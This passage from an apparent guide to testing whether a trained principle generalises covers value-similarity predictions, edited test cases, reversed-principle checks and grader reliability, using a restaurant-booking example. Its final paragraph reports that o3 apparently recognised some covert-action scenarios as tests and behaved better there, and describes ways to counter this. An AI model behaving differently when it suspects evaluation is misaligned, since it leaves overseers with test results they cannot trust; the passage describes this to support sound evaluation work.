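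The simplest method, comparing the descriptions of two values, barely predicted whether they would rise together. The rank correlation between the similarity of the descriptions and the measured effect was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same ranking. Methods that used the model's internal activity did better, and the best of them reached a correlation of 0.45. One such method takes the average activity for responses that support a value, subtracts the average for responses that oppose it, and compares the resulting directions for two values.

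No measure of similarity could have reached a correlation of 1, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty might affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty. The researchers put the ceiling at 0.89. The correlation of 0.45 is well below that and accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings (0.45² ≈ 0.20). Similarity can suggest which side effects to test for, but it can't replace the tests.

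The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on 64 different sets of six values. They inserted a message that violated those values into a conversation and checked whether the model's next reply returned to the values. Models resisted the message better when the values in their set had more similar internal representations, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' descriptions did not significantly predict resistance.

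For the restaurant principle, a developer could measure which other traits lie close to asking for missing facts. If general reluctance to act is one of them, the developer would add far tests in which the model has everything it needs and should proceed. But the method would not show whether a particular set of bookings teaches the model to ask about short requests, because it represents each value with generic examples and its prediction does not account for the incidental features of the developer's own data.

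### Passing for the wrong reason

A principle edit can give the answer away. In "Book me a table for Friday, but I don't know yet how many of us are coming," the user mentions the missing fact, so a model that never checks for missing facts may still ask about it. The edit should leave the fact out without comment. An edit can also make the task harder, as the hard versions in *MATH-Perturb* did on purpose. On one of Gardner and colleagues' reading tasks, even experts scored lower on the edited versions (88.4%) than on the originals (95.2%). To check whether added difficulty explains a model's failures, the author can state the principle in the prompt and repeat the failed cases. A model that still fails may be unable to apply the principle, whatever it learned from the demonstrations.

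A model may also pass because it already behaved that way. Running the test before training, or without the demonstrations, shows how much of the score is new. When the principle is written in the prompt, the author can also test the model by reversing it. *LUDIUS* (2026), a test of how robots behave around people, includes a version that states social norms and another that reverses them. Of 57 cases that models passed under the original norms, they passed 56 under the reversed ones, so they were following the stated norms and not just their habits. Someone writing a prompt for restaurant bookings could replace the principle with "If the party size is missing, assume two and book the table." If the model still asks for the party size, it is ignoring the instruction.

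Graders also make mistakes. *AM-Bench* needed written criteria even for deciding whether a reply contains a question. A direct request for information counts even without a question mark, but an optional offer unrelated to the task does not. Under those criteria, a model that asks a question also gets credit even if it continues without waiting for an answer. In the restaurant example, this would pass a model that asks for the party size and books a table for two in the same turn, even though it has not followed the principle. The author should check the booking as well as the reply.

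Broader qualities are much harder to grade. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), 19 outside experts judged whether conversations met criteria such as helping a user learn, and two experts agreed in only 44% to 73% of cases, depending on the criterion. A model grader can't be more reliable than the standard it is supposed to match. Agreement is better when the criteria are concrete. The grader in *LUDIUS* matched the majority of three people on about 90% of the sampled items, roughly as often as the people matched each other. An author should measure how often the grader agrees with people separately for each kind of edit, because a grader biased toward polite, detailed replies could favor needless questions and still agree with people most of the time.

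Finally, a model may recognize the test and behave better than it otherwise would, as o3 apparently did in some of the covert-action scenarios. Google DeepMind's team checked the realism of each conversation at the start of an audit to make this less likely. Three nearly identical bookings in one conversation look like a test, so each edited request should go in a separate conversation. Base cases taken from real requests also look more natural than invented ones. After release, the author can read a sample of ordinary conversations, with the users' permission, and count how often the model guessed a missing fact. If it guesses much more often there than in the test, the test score is too optimistic, even if the model never mentioned being tested.
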